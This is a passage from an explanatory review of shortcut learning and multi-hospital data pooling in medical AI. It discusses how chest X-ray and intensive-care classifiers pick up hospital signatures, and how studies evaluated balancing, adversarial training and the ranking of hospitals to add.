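The first term rewards correct diagnosis, and the second rewards scores from which the adversary can predict the beam direction no better than chance. This happens when the scores have the same distribution for both directions. The adversary trains for a full pass over the data for each classifier step, because a badly trained adversary could fail even when the scores still reveal the beam direction.

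Janizek and colleagues tested the resulting classifier on held-out Stanford patients and on images from a Boston hospital. The same program had extracted both hospitals' labels from the radiologists' reports, which removed one possible cause of disagreement. They also compared their method with three simpler remedies.

| Training method | AUC at Stanford | AUC at Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.791 | 0.703 |
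| Against the adversary | 0.747 | 0.739 |
| Beam direction as an additional input | 0.793 | 0.715 |
| Deleting images until the pneumonia rates match | 0.684 | 0.689 |
| Sampling images so that the rates match | 0.685 | 0.648 |

Training against the adversary lowered performance by 0.044 at Stanford and raised it by 0.036 at the other hospital. The loss at Stanford is expected, because beam direction helps to predict the label there and the new classifier can't use it. Deleting images removed 77,117 X-rays, 35% of the training set, which may be why that method did so badly. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because it comes from three training runs per method, one pair of hospitals, and a Stanford test set with 100 pneumonia images.

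The adversary can also test an ordinary classifier. A network could recover both the beam direction and the patient's sex almost perfectly from the X-ray itself. An adversary could recover the beam direction fairly well from the ordinary classifier's pneumonia score, but the sex no better than chance. Pneumonia rates for men and women at Stanford were nearly equal, 2.39% and 2.42%, so knowing the sex did not help predict the label. Recovering a property from the score is much stronger evidence that the classifier uses it than recovering it from the image, which shows only that the classifier could. It is not proof, because a score that tracked the disease perfectly would also reveal something about any property associated with the disease.

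For the same reason, the method cannot work on the COVID-19 pools with one source per label. If the adversary is trained to recover the source, training favours a score that carries no information about the source. Source and label are identical in these pools, so such a score also carries no information about the disease, and its AUC on the pool is 0.5. DeGrave and colleagues make this objection to methods that try to make a network's output or internal features independent of the data source. For these methods to work, the pool must contain some diseased and some healthy images from the same source.

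### A benchmark against ordinary training, and later work

Researchers have proposed many other methods for domain generalisation, which means training on data from several hospitals so that the classifier works at a new one. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) compared seven of these methods with ordinary training on the pooled data. Some give more weight to the hospital with the highest loss. Others penalise differences in loss between hospitals, or make the network's internal features statistically similar across hospitals. Adversarial training has a similar aim to this last approach, but none of the seven methods used an adversary. The training images came from Stanford and Boston, and the test images came from PadChest, a Spanish collection.

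No training method was consistently best. For eight findings predicted together, ordinary training had an AUC of 0.862 in Spain, and the seven alternatives ranged from 0.794 to 0.857. For pneumonia alone, ordinary training had an AUC of 0.718, and the alternatives ranged from 0.600 to 0.756. The highest score came from a method that matches the averages and correlations of internal features across hospitals. Its lead of 0.038 may be due to chance, because the result for ordinary training had a standard deviation of 0.053 across repeats. The ranking also changed when the researchers used NIH images to choose each method's settings. For the eight findings, a method that had scored lower than ordinary training then scored higher, by 0.860 to 0.845.

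A network trained on Spanish images as well as the others reached 0.900 for the eight findings, so better performance was possible, but none of the methods achieved it.

The same benchmark included a much cruder shortcut. The researchers used intensive-care records to predict which patients would die, and added a column that copied the correct answer with some errors. In the harshest version, the copy was wrong for 0%, 10% and 20% of patients in the three training regions and for 90% in the test region. With ordinary training, the AUC fell from 0.88 without the column to 0.31 with it. Some of the other methods did better here, but the best reached only 0.40, which is worse than guessing and of no use to a hospital. Two or three training sites may be too few to identify which associations are stable.

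Later methods have concentrated on shortcuts the developer can name. In *MIMM-X*, Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025) divide a network's internal features into one block for the diagnosis and one for each known confounder. During training, a penalty lowers the mutual information between the diagnosis block and the others, which is how much one can learn about either from the other. They tested the method on telling younger people from older ones in brain scans from two large population studies, one German and one British. They chose the training scans so that age group went with both sex and study in 90% of cases. An ordinary network was right for 96.3% of new scans with the same associations and 27.2% of scans with the associations reversed. Their method was right for 84.2% and 82.8%, respectively.

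However, plain rebalancing, which shows the network the rarer combinations more often, scored 91.8% and 81.9%, and on a test set without any association it scored 87.3% against the other approach's 82.6%. In Fay and colleagues' chest X-ray experiments, where sex and age were among the confounders, the two approaches were also close on reversed data. They point out that rebalancing more than tripled the number of training samples in the brain experiment and therefore needed more computing. Both approaches require the developer to know the confounders in advance. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes a free tool, AutoQC, that may help with this. It summarises a large X-ray collection and picks out images for a person to review before training starts.

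Johnny, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification*, tested another version of the method that gives more weight to the hospital with the highest loss. They used it to detect COVID-19 in three-dimensional lung scans from four centres. They scored each centre by F1, averaged over the two classes. F1 combines the share of flagged patients who are ill with the share of ill patients who are flagged. The mean score across the centres rose from 0.804 with ordinary training, weighted to balance the classes, to 0.835. But a different loss function, which concentrates on difficult cases and uses no information about centres, reached 0.827. One centre scored 0.489 with every method. Its validation set contained no COVID-19 patients, so the F1 for that class was zero and the highest possible score was 0.5. All the scans used for scoring came from the same four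 centres as the training data, so the experiment gives little evidence of how well the method would work at other centres.

Even a proper test at new hospitals can be hard to interpret. Krones (2026), in *From pre-training to downstream performance*, trained networks on NIH X-rays and tested them on X-rays from Hanoi, Spain and Stanford. A standard network, first trained on ordinary photographs, had an average AUC over five findings of 0.807 on new NIH patients. It scored higher in Hanoi (0.852) and Spain (0.872), but lower at Stanford (0.712). Possible reasons include differences in disease frequency and image quality. Zech and colleagues had already pointed out that inaccurate labels at the training hospital can make a classifier score lower there than on a carefully labelled set elsewhere. Repeated training runs that differed only in their random starting points also disagreed more at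 the new sites, with a standard deviation of 0.0015 at NIH, 0.0083 in Hanoi and 0.0135 in Spain. Two classifiers that perform almost identically at the hospital where they were trained may therefore differ noticeably at another.

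## Four chest X-ray collections combined in pairs: when a second hospital lowers accuracy

Zech and colleagues studied one disease and one pair of training hospitals. *When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) made the same kind of comparison for nine labels and every pair of four large X-ray collections. In 43% of the comparisons, training on two hospitals gave lower worst-group accuracy than training on one.

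MIMIC comes from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, NIH from Maryland and PadChest from Spain. The table shows the percentage of frontal X-rays in each collection that have each label.

| Label | MIMIC | CheXpert | NIH | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 6.82 | 2.43 | 1.31 | 4.84 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 17.05 | 12.38 | 2.51 | 9.15 |
| Oedema (fluid in the lungs) | 11.83 | 26.01 | 2.11 | 1.23 |
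| Effusion (fluid around the lungs) | 23.18 | 40.28 | 11.94 | 5.99 |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 20.11 | 15.47 | 10.33 | 5.50 |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lungs) | 4.19 | 9.25 | 4.66 | 0.31 |
| Consolidation (airless, filled lung tissue) | 4.67 | 6.81 | 4.19 | 1.56 |
| Any of these seven | 50.73 | 70.35 | 28.04 | 23.03 |
| Nothing abnormal found | 34.76 | 8.98 | 53.65 | 36.12 |
| Number of images | 243,000 | 192,000 | 113,000 | 100,000 |

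Label frequencies differ greatly between the collections. Pneumothorax, for example, is thirty times as common in CheXpert as in PadChest, so knowing which collection an X-ray came from helps predict its label even without the image.

The researchers trained a separate 121-layer network for each label, on each collection alone and on each of the six pairs, with three training runs per combination. Their published code draws batches of equal size from both hospitals at every training step, so each hospital has a weight of ½ in the pool regardless of its size.

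Each comparison uses a first hospital, a second hospital to add, and a label, which gives 4 × 3 × 9 = 108 comparisons. The one-hospital and two-hospital classifiers were tested on the same new patients from both hospitals. Diseased and healthy patients at the two hospitals form four groups.

### Why 43% is surprising

Adding images from a second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 comparisons. One would expect it to rise nearly every time, because two of the four test groups come from the second hospital and the one-hospital classifier was trained on no images from there.

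Classifiers trained on one of these collections often do badly on the others. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven network designs on each of the four. Averaged over six labels, the AUCs of the networks trained on MIMIC were 0.76 to 0.89 on new MIMIC patients, but only 0.50 to 0.58 on CheXpert. Accuracy on CheXpert has so much room to improve that adding some CheXpert images to the training data ought to help.

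The 43% is a rough figure because it counts drops of any size. PadChest has about 310 pneumothorax images, and only a tenth of the patients went into the test set, so this group has about 31 test images. A single changed answer moves its accuracy by about three percentage points. Some of the 47 drops are probably due to chance, as are some of the 61 improvements. Still, the result suggests that adding hospitals does not reliably improve a classifier.

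Pooling also adds training images, which is useful in itself. To remove this advantage, Compton and colleagues randomly discarded images from each pool until it was the same size as the first hospital's collection. Worst-group accuracy then fell in 51% of comparisons, so some of the benefit in the original experiment had come from the number of images alone. Pooling still helped in the other 49%, so variety or closeness to the test data must have some value too.

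### The shortcut group and the leftover group

Compton and colleagues attribute the drops to a shortcut in which the model uses the hospital to predict the label. When MIMIC and NIH images are pooled, for example, the pneumonia label is about five times as common at MIMIC as at NIH, so "MIMIC means pneumonia, NIH means healthy" is a crude but informative rule. The cases this rule gets right are the shortcut group, and those it gets wrong are the leftover group.

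| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | Shortcut group | Leftover group |
| NIH | Leftover group | Shortcut group |

If a network starts to rely on which hospital an image came from, its accuracy should rise in the shortcut group and fall in the leftover group. Better use of the signs of disease should not lower accuracy in either group. The rise and fall occurred together in 37 of the 47 harmed cases (79%).

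This is good evidence that the hospital affected the predictions, but it doesn't show that the networks had become worse at recognizing disease in the lungs. Suppose an X-ray shows signs that are 30 times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. Bayes' rule gives a 69% probability of pneumonia at MIMIC's disease frequency and 28% at NIH's. An ideal classifier trained only on MIMIC would assign 69% to such an image from either hospital and classify it as pneumonia. One trained on both hospitals, and able to distinguish their images, would assign 28% to the NIH image and classify it as healthy.

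The model therefore starts to misclassify NIH patients who have pneumonia and show these signs, which lowers accuracy in that part of the leftover group. It also starts to classify healthy NIH patients with the same signs correctly. The adjustment is correct for NIH on average, since 72% of its patients with such an image don't have pneumonia. It would cause more errors at a hospital whose images resemble NIH's but where pneumonia is more common.

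Some of the measured harm may therefore come from what is in effect a stricter threshold for diagnosing disease at the hospital with fewer cases. Lowering every NIH score by the same amount would leave the AUC within NIH unchanged, and staff there could undo the effect by lowering the threshold. Rafferty and Rajan's results make this more plausible. With thresholds set at the training hospital, most of their classifiers raised far too many alarms at other hospitals. Training on some images from the second hospital would presumably correct that, but would then miss some diseased patients whom the excess alarms had caught.

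Selection also affects the count of 37 out of 47. The researchers chose these 47 cases because accuracy had fallen in the worst group, which is usually part of the leftover group, so the choice itself makes a fall in leftover accuracy more likely. To check for this, we would need to know how often the same pattern occurs among the 61 improved cases, but the researchers give the count only for the harmed ones.

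They also report that, after pooling, the worst group belonged to the leftover group in 44 of the 47 harmed cases (94%) and in 92 of all 108. By subtraction, the same was true of 48 of the 61 cases that pooling improved (79%). Most of these labels are rare, so the worst group will usually be one of the two diseased groups. One of these is always in the shortcut group and the other in the leftover group, so one might expect a figure of about half if the hospital made no difference. The higher percentages in both sets of cases suggest that networks often used the hospital even where pooling helped overall, though the hospital with fewer diseased patients also provides fewer examples of the disease to learn from.

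### Disease frequency and the difficulty of the task

For most labels, pooling gave worse results when the added hospital had a lower disease frequency than the first. Compton and colleagues fitted a straight line for each label, relating the change in worst-group accuracy to the logarithm of the ratio of the two frequencies. The fitted values correlated with the actual changes at 0.57. Consistent with this, adding NIH, which has a low frequency for most labels, lowered worst-group accuracy in 59% of cases, compared with 44% for PadChest, 37% for CheXpert and 33% for MIMIC.

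This result does not directly support the shortcut explanation, because adding NIH to MIMIC produces the same pool as adding MIMIC to NIH, with the same association between hospital and disease. The two-hospital classifier and the test set are also the same. The two comparisons differ only in which one-hospital classifier serves as the baseline.

One can show this from the fit itself. Let $r$ be the log-ratio when NIH is the added hospital, so that it is $-r$ when MIMIC is, and write $W$ for the worst-group accuracy of each classifier. The two comparisons together contribute the following to the numerator of the fitted slope:

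$$r\,(W_{\text{both}}-W_{\text{MIMIC}})-r\,(W_{\text{both}}-W_{\text{NIH}})=r\,(W_{\text{NIH}}-W_{\text{MIMIC}}).$$

The accuracy of the pooled classifier cancels out, so the slope reflects a difference between classifiers trained where a disease is common and those trained where it is rare. The former tend to have higher worst-group accuracy, probably because they diagnose the disease more readily. This trend would exist even if no network had ever used a hospital signature. A developer who has data from a hospital where the disease is common and adds data from one where it is rare should still check how many diseased patients the new classifier misses.

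Adding a hospital almost always improved worst-group accuracy for cardiomegaly, but for pneumonia it brought few improvements and many large drops. This difference is harder to explain because both labels vary in frequency by a factor of five or more across the four collections, which creates a strong potential shortcut for both.

Compton and colleagues suggest that a network gains more from knowing the hospital when the condition is harder to see. An enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) is easier to see than pneumonia, which would explain why the median worst-group accuracy was 0.36 for cardiomegaly and 0.16 for pneumonia. This is plausible, but the explanation was proposed after the fact and covers two of the nine labels. The researchers also mention that labelling rules may differ between hospitals, which could produce a similar contrast.

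### Recovering the hospital from a disease classifier

Zech and colleagues had trained a network specifically to identify the hospital an X-ray came from. Compton and colleagues asked whether networks trained to detect disease also contain information about the hospital.

Just before its output, their network represents each image as 1,024 numbers, called its internal features. The researchers trained a linear classifier to identify the hospital from the features of test images, using equal numbers of images from each hospital. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so it can detect only information that the network already represents fairly simply. The researchers also ran the test separately on diseased and healthy images, because otherwise the linear classifier could have guessed the hospital from the disease.

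For all 90 networks examined, a linear classifier using the network's features could identify the hospital almost perfectly, even when the network had never seen that hospital in training. From the same features, a linear classifier could recognise the disease, which the networks had been trained to detect, with an accuracy of only about 70% to 80%.

With 1,024 numbers per image, a classifier might be able to separate any two sets of images. Compton and colleagues checked this by running the procedure on images from a single hospital, and accuracy was about 50%, as expected by chance. In a sample of the linear classifiers, no small set of features accounted for most of the total weight, so a developer could not remove the signature by deleting a few features.

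### Hospital signatures in 64 pixels

The researchers then trained networks to predict the hospital using only a small square from the centre of the image. With four hospitals, random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Width of the square in pixels | Accuracy, four hospitals | Accuracy, MIMIC or CheXpert against NIH or PadChest |
|---|---|---|
| 224 (whole image) | 99.9% | 100% |
| 128 | 99.4% | 100% |
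| 64 | 97.4% | 100% |
| 32 | 90.4% | 100% |
| 16 | 79.6% | 100% |
| 8 | 73.0% | 99.6% |

An 8-by-8-pixel square covers about 0.1% of the image. It is too small to contain a corner marker or the outline of an organ, so the signature must also lie in fine texture or brightness. Cropping or painting over the markers, as several teams did with the COVID-19 images, cannot remove the signature.

A later study, *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (Dack and Dai, 2025), suggests a mundane explanation for the last column. Dack and Dai used the same four collections and had to convert the NIH and PadChest images from PNG to JPG to match the other two. JPG compression discards fine detail in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, whereas PNG keeps every pixel. The two groups that a network could separate almost perfectly from 64 pixels therefore differ in file format. This may be a coincidence, and it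 would not explain how networks also told apart collections that share a format. But if file format is the cause, part of the "hospital" signature arose when somebody saved the files for publication, not when a technician took the X-ray.

Dack and Dai gave all the files the same format, compression setting and size, then cropped each image to the lungs and blacked out the upper corners. A network still identified each image's collection with an F1 score of 99%. It scored nearly the same with only the heart and lung tissue visible, and 94% when they shrank the cropped images to 32 by 32 pixels. Shuffling all the pixels, which preserves only the range of brightness values, reduced the score to 63% for cropped images and 58% for heart and lungs. Both scores are more than twice the chance level.

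They conclude that brightness and texture drive the differences and that anatomical structure is largely irrelevant. However, a network given only white outlines of the organs scored 89%. The outlines contain no texture, so position or body shape must also differ, unless texture affected how the program drew them. The left lung filled 17% of the average PadChest image and 12% of the average CheXpert image. Matching the brightness of two hospitals' images would therefore leave other differences between them.

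### Why a recoverable signature does not prove a shortcut

The linear classifiers could identify an image's hospital from the features of networks trained at only one hospital. Every training image came from the same place, so the hospital could not have helped those networks predict the label. Compton and colleagues cite earlier work in which even a network with random, untrained weights tended to group X-rays by scanner. A network that converts pixels into 1,024 numbers will preserve many properties of an image, whether or not they help with the diagnosis.

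The final layer determines whether hospital information in the features affects the diagnosis. Suppose a network has two features, one that tracks cloudy patches in the lung and one that tracks the hospital. If the final layer computes the disease score by giving the first a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0, anyone can identify the hospital from the features, but changing the hospital signal will not change the diagnosis. Janizek and colleagues avoided part of this problem by trying to recover a confounder from the disease score alone.

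Networks also vary in how much they rely on an available shortcut. For *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) sorted breast MRI images from one hospital so that a chosen property matched the label perfectly in training. In one version, every tumour image came from a 1.5-tesla scanner and every tumour-free image from a 3-tesla one. Networks correctly classified 99% of validation images with the same association, but only 52% to 55% of ordinary test images. Test accuracy was 71% to 72% when the property was ethnicity and 74% to 77% when it was type of surgery. Networks trained on similar or larger numbers of patients without such an association scored 77% to 82%.

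(This experiment does not fully separate a signature that the network ignores from one that it can't see. The type of surgery may leave little trace in an image taken before the operation.)

A talk summarised by Computer Vision News (2024) reached a related conclusion, that how strongly a network encodes a patient attribute does not predict how fairly it treats the groups. A better test of whether the network uses the attribute is to reverse the attribute's association with the label and see whether accuracy drops, as Fay and colleagues did with their classifiers. The leftover group is a test set of this kind, since every case in it contradicts the association between hospital and disease. The changes in group accuracy, though ambiguous, are therefore much better evidence of a shortcut than the near-perfect recovery of the hospital.

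### Balancing the disease frequencies

If the shortcut exists because disease frequencies differ, the simplest remedy is to make them equal. Compton and colleagues kept all the images from the hospital with the higher frequency and discarded healthy images from the other until the frequencies matched. This method, called undersampling, can remove most of a collection. NIH has about 1,480 pneumonia images among 113,000, so matching MIMIC's frequency of 6.82% leaves only about 21,700 NIH images. When PadChest is matched to CheXpert for pneumothorax, only about 3,400 of its 100,000 images remain.

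In the 47 cases where pooling had done harm, balancing improved worst-group accuracy over the unbalanced pool 45 times. The balanced pool beat training on the first hospital alone in only 33 of the 47, so in the other 14 the developer would still have done better not to add the second hospital. In the 61 cases where pooling had helped, balancing did worse than the unbalanced pool 26 times, probably because it threw away so many images. When the researchers held training-set size fixed, balancing lowered worst-group accuracy in 16% of comparisons instead of 27%.

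The results for each added hospital suggest that about 21 of the 108 balanced pools were worse than a single hospital, down from 47. Balancing tended to help most where the original frequencies differed most, with a correlation of 0.74 between the fitted and actual changes.

These results fit the shortcut explanation, but balancing by discarding healthy images also raises the overall disease frequency. With the two hospitals weighted equally, the pneumonia frequency in the MIMIC and NIH pool rises from 4.1% to 6.8%. A network trained on a higher proportion of diseased cases will diagnose the disease more readily everywhere, so accuracy in the diseased groups will tend to rise even if the network never used the hospital as a cue. Zech and colleagues' artificial pools avoided this problem because they varied the gap in disease frequency between the hospitals while holding the overall frequency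 at about 5%.

### How label and hospital can stay dependent after balancing

Balancing makes the label $y$ and the hospital $h$ independent in the pool as a whole, so that $P(y,h)=P(y)P(h)$. They can still be dependent among images that look alike:

$$P(y,h\mid x)\neq P(y\mid x)\,P(h\mid x).$$

Suppose half the patients at each of two hospitals, A and B, are diseased. Disease raises the brightness of the lung region by one unit, and so does the image processing at B. If healthy patients at A have brightness 0, diseased patients at B have brightness 2. Diseased patients at A and healthy patients at B both have brightness 1, so diagnosing them from brightness requires knowing which hospital the image came from.

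Suppose that each film carries a letter that names the right hospital 90% of the time. The letter is unrelated to disease across the whole pool, but among images with brightness 1, the probability of disease is 90% if the letter is A and 10% if it is B. The best classifier for this balanced pool therefore uses the letter. It misclassifies a tenth of the diseased patients at A and a tenth of the healthy patients at B. At a third hospital that processes images as A does but prints B's letter, it will miss every diseased patient.

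If the letter were always right, the classifier would make no errors at A or B, but it would still fail at the third hospital. This is why *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021), whose theory Compton and colleagues draw on, singles out shortcuts that can be read only imperfectly from the image. *Unlocking AI outside the training distribution* (Puli, 2024) describes a class of dataset shifts in which classifiers trained on balanced data can do worse than random guessing.

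Compton and colleagues see a sign of this in their data. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis, and the hospital was hardest to predict from the internal features of the atelectasis networks, with 93% accuracy compared with 99% for the others. This is only one label out of nine, so the example is at most suggestive.

The researchers acknowledge that they tested only one way of balancing. A developer could instead give more weight to the rarer combinations of hospital and label. This discards no data, but earlier studies found that it works about as well as undersampling. The researchers trained only one network size, on one label at a time, never combined more than two collections, and used only chest X-rays. During training, they chose which version of each network to keep by its average F1 over the two classes. Choosing by worst-group accuracy might have produced better two-hospital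 classifiers. They also offer no rule for deciding in advance whether to pool data.

### Adding cancers from other collections to a mammography programme

Rafferty and Rajan, like Dack and Dai, confirmed that a network can identify which of these four collections an image came from, but neither team tested how combining the collections affects a disease classifier. The closest later test uses mammograms. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) started with about 6,000 examinations from a breast screening programme in Newfoundland and Labrador. Few of these had suspicious findings, so the team added abnormal cases from a Chinese collection and a collection of scanned films. All the healthy images still came from the screening programme.

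The classifier was a network already trained on mammograms, with its weights kept fixed and only a new final layer trained. On new Newfoundland patients, the AUC was 0.737 with local training images alone. It fell to 0.644 with the Chinese cases added, to 0.640 with the scanned films added instead, and to 0.620 with both. These AUCs compare patients within one screening programme, so a changed threshold cannot explain the loss. Here, the added data made the classifier worse at ranking patients.

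The same fixed network could also tell the three collections apart almost perfectly, and Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues conclude that the added cases pushed the classifier towards detecting the source of an image instead of disease. This doesn't fit well with their results from tests in which some of the abnormal images came from the added collections. A classifier that had learned to detect the source should have easily separated those images from the healthy Newfoundland ones, but the AUCs were only about 0.65. The final layer seems to have learned surprisingly little from the added cases, even about where they came from. One other possible explanation is that the obvious tumours in the added collections conflicted with the faint signs typical of screening, and a single trainable layer may be too simple to handle both.

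## Intensive-care records: choosing which hospitals to add

A hospital that wants a classifier usually starts with its own records and must decide whether to ask another hospital for more. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) studied this decision using eICU, a public database of about 200,000 intensive-care stays at 208 American hospitals. The task was to predict 24-hour mortality from vital signs, laboratory results and patient details instead of images.

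The study used 12 hospitals with more than 2,000 stays each, drawing 1,500 stays from each for training and 400 for testing. Each hospital served in turn as the target, with the other 11 as candidates to add, which gives 132 comparisons. In each comparison, one classifier was trained on the target's 1,500 training stays and another on those plus 1,500 from the candidate. Both were then tested on the target's 400 test stays.

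The researchers used three kinds of model. Logistic regression adds up weighted measurements. LightGBM builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones (this is called boosting). The LSTM is a neural network that reads a patient's measurements in order of time. Only the LSTM belongs to deep learning, and the researchers kept it small because they had so few training records. They repeated every experiment on 25 splits of the data and averaged the results. The heat maps in *The Data Addition Dilemma* give these totals:

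| Model | AUC rose | AUC fell | No change to three decimals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 105 | 23 | 4 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 111 | 18 | 3 |
| LSTM (neural network) | 107 | 22 | 3 |

Adding a hospital therefore helped about 80% of the time or more. With logistic regression, the AUC rose by 0.015 on average, and most of the falls were tiny. It rose by more than 0.01 in 71 additions and fell by more than 0.01 in only 6. The paper's results mostly support adding data, although its title and abstract stress the danger.

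The losses were also concentrated at particular hospitals. With logistic regression, adding hospital 188 (eICU identifies hospitals only by number) lowered the AUC at 8 of the 11 targets. With LightGBM, 9 of the 18 falls in AUC occurred at a single target, hospital 199. By contrast, adding hospital 73's records to the target's own raised the AUC at 9 of 11 targets, even though a logistic regression trained only on hospital 73's patients did worse at every other hospital than one trained on that hospital's own patients, by as much as 0.23.

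Shen and colleagues also measured accuracy in the worst-served group of patients, defining groups by race, sex or age instead of by hospital and true label. With logistic regression, this accuracy rose in 51 comparisons, fell in 64 and stayed the same in 17. These results are too noisy to show whether adding hospitals helps or harms minority patients, although they look much worse than the AUC results. Individual changes range from −0.92 to +0.75, and at hospital 199, ten of the eleven changes are multiples of 0.25, as a group of four patients would produce.

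### Sample size and divergence from the target

A training set of $n$ stays, $n_i$ of them from hospital $i$, has the pooled distribution $P_n=\sum_i (n_i/n)\,P_i$. Let $Q$ be the distribution at the target hospital, and let $\delta(P,Q)$ be a divergence, a number that is zero when two distributions are identical and positive when they differ. If divergence added linearly, a training set from two hospitals would have

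$$\delta(P_n,Q)=\frac{n_1}{n}\,\delta(P_1,Q)+\frac{n_2}{n}\,\delta(P_2,Q).$$

For example, combining 1,000 records at divergence 0.1 with 9,000 at 0.5 would give an average divergence of 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.46. With ten times as many records, chance peculiarities of individual patients matter less, but the model is fitted to a population much less like the target's. Its accuracy at the target may rise or fall, depending on which effect is larger.

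Divergence need not add linearly when hospitals are pooled, because their differences can cancel. For example, a target might have equal numbers of men and women, while one source has only men and another only women, with all three alike in other respects. Each source is far from the target, but an equal mixture of the two matches it exactly. A common measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log\big(P(x)/Q(x)\big)$ over cases drawn from $P$. With the source or mixture as $P$ and the target as $Q$, it is 0.69 for each source and 0 for the mixture.

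Shen and colleagues work with f-divergences, a family that includes this one. These are convex, so a mixture's divergence never exceeds the weighted average of its parts' divergences, and the 0.46 above is therefore an upper bound.

They use convexity to prove a lemma about when adding a hospital moves the pool away from the target. Let $c$ be the amount by which the weighted average exceeds the pool's actual divergence, and let $k$ be the last hospital added. If

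$$\delta(P_k,Q)-\frac{n}{n_k}\,c\;\ge\;\delta(P_n,Q),$$

then the pool is at least as far from the target as it was without hospital $k$. To prove this, they note that by convexity the old pool's divergence is at most

$$\frac{n\,[\delta(P_n,Q)+c]-n_k\,\delta(P_k,Q)}{n-n_k},$$

and the condition is exactly what makes this fraction no larger than $\delta(P_n,Q)$. In the numerical example $c$ is zero and 0.5 exceeds 0.46, so the lemma applies, and the divergence has indeed risen from 0.1 to 0.46.

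The lemma is correct but doesn't help much with the decision. Its condition includes the divergence of the finished pool, and anyone who knew that could compare it directly with the old pool's. The condition is also sufficient but not necessary, so with several hospitals already in the pool, the divergence can rise even when the condition fails.

The lemma is about divergence, so Shen and colleagues cite an earlier theorem to connect it to error. The theorem bounds the error at the target by the sum of the error on the training distribution, a divergence term, and the combined error of the best single classifier for both distributions. A higher bound does not imply a higher error. The bound also has no term for the number of records, so it omits the benefit of a larger sample, which is half of the trade-off.

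An experiment outside medicine shows the trade-off more directly. The researchers trained models to predict people's incomes from census records, first using 4,000 people from South Dakota and then adding 12,000 from California. Accuracy in South Dakota fell by 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points for four of the five kinds of model, the exception being XGBoost, another method based on boosted trees. But on a test set drawn from both states, the accuracy of logistic regression rose from 76.8% to 78.4%. Adding data from elsewhere can therefore improve a model's average accuracy across places while reducing it in the place where the project began.

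### Ranking candidate hospitals before training

With 11 candidates, trying every combination is expensive, and a hospital may want to know whether another's records are worth having before it negotiates for all of them. Shen and colleagues propose a cheap ranking:

1. Take a sample of patients from the candidate hospital and one from the target.
2. Train a logistic regression to tell which hospital a patient came from.
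3. Average the probability of "candidate" that it gives to the candidate's own patients. With samples of equal size, an average near 0.5 means that the two hospitals look alike, and an average near 1 means that they are easy to tell apart.
4. Prefer the candidates with the lowest scores.

The score in effect measures how strong the hospital signature is. It works equally well with or without data on whether each patient died, so a candidate hospital doesn't need to supply outcomes. It also doesn't need to supply many patient records, because scores computed from 100 records correlated at 0.97 with scores computed from 2,000.

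The score predicts performance only weakly. Across pairs of hospitals, it had a correlation of −0.30 with the change in AUC when a logistic regression was trained at the candidate hospital instead of at the target. This is statistically significant but accounts for only about 9% of the variation. Estimates of the Kullback–Leibler divergence predicted the change less well, and differences in age, sex, race and death rates had no significant correlation with it. Developers care about the change in AUC from adding a hospital's records, which had a correlation of 0.47 with the change from training elsewhere, so the score is only an indirect and weak guide to it.

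The researchers then tested the ranking by adding three hospitals at once. For hospital 199, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.842 with local records only, 0.855 with the three best-ranked hospitals added and 0.826 with the three worst-ranked. Adding a random mixture of records from all the hospitals left the AUC at 0.842. At hospital 443, adding the three best-ranked hospitals also worked better than adding the three worst-ranked, although even the worst-ranked three helped the LSTM slightly.

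This test covers only two targets, hospitals 443 and 199. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) describes hospital 443 as having younger patients and more African Americans, and hospital 199 as having a typical age profile and more white patients. Despite these differences, the same three hospitals (300, 458 and 167) came out best for both, and hospitals 73 and 252 were among the worst three for both. The ranking may therefore reflect which hospitals are good or bad sources for any target, rather than which ones suit a particular target. Hospital 73, for example, has a death rate of 1.9%, against 5% to 10% elsewhere, so its 1,500 training records contain fewer than 30 deaths.

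The results for single additions also fit the ranking poorly. Hospital 167 was among the three best-ranked for hospital 199, but adding it alone lowered hospital 199's AUC by 0.023, the largest fall in the whole logistic-regression table. Hospital 443 was among the three worst-ranked, but adding it gave hospital 199 its largest gain, 0.020. The three best-ranked hospitals were therefore the better group, but some individual hospitals were ranked wrongly. The ranking seems reasonable as a first screen if the developer then trains with and without the new records and compares the results on local patients.

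Others have since worked on the same decision. *Predicting data value before collection* (2025) ranks sources before anyone collects outcomes from them, assuming that populations differ through many small random shifts rather than one large one. In *Collaborative Prediction*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) give an algorithm for deciding when to merge datasets and prove that it reduces the expected loss with high probability.

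### Pooling for a hospital that has no records to offer

Shen and colleagues always included 1,500 patients from the test hospital in the training data. The case for pooling is strongest when a developer has no data from the hospital where the classifier will be used, as happens when a company sells one product to many hospitals and can't collect data from each first.

In an early study of eICU data, Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018) found in *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients* that a single model trained on data from many hospitals transferred well to others, even compared with a model retrained on the new hospital's own data.

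Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023), in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, ran a harder test on four databases from three countries: eICU, MIMIC-IV from Boston, and one database each from Amsterdam and Switzerland. After exclusions, 311,400 stays remained. Their models, all deep networks, predicted death, acute kidney injury and sepsis (organ failure caused by infection). They trained the pooled networks on three databases and tested them on the fourth.

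Networks trained on a single database sometimes performed badly on others. The AUC of one trained on Amsterdam data to predict kidney injury fell by 0.21 on eICU. The pooled networks did much better. The next table shows their results for the databases where local training gave the lowest and highest AUC on each task.

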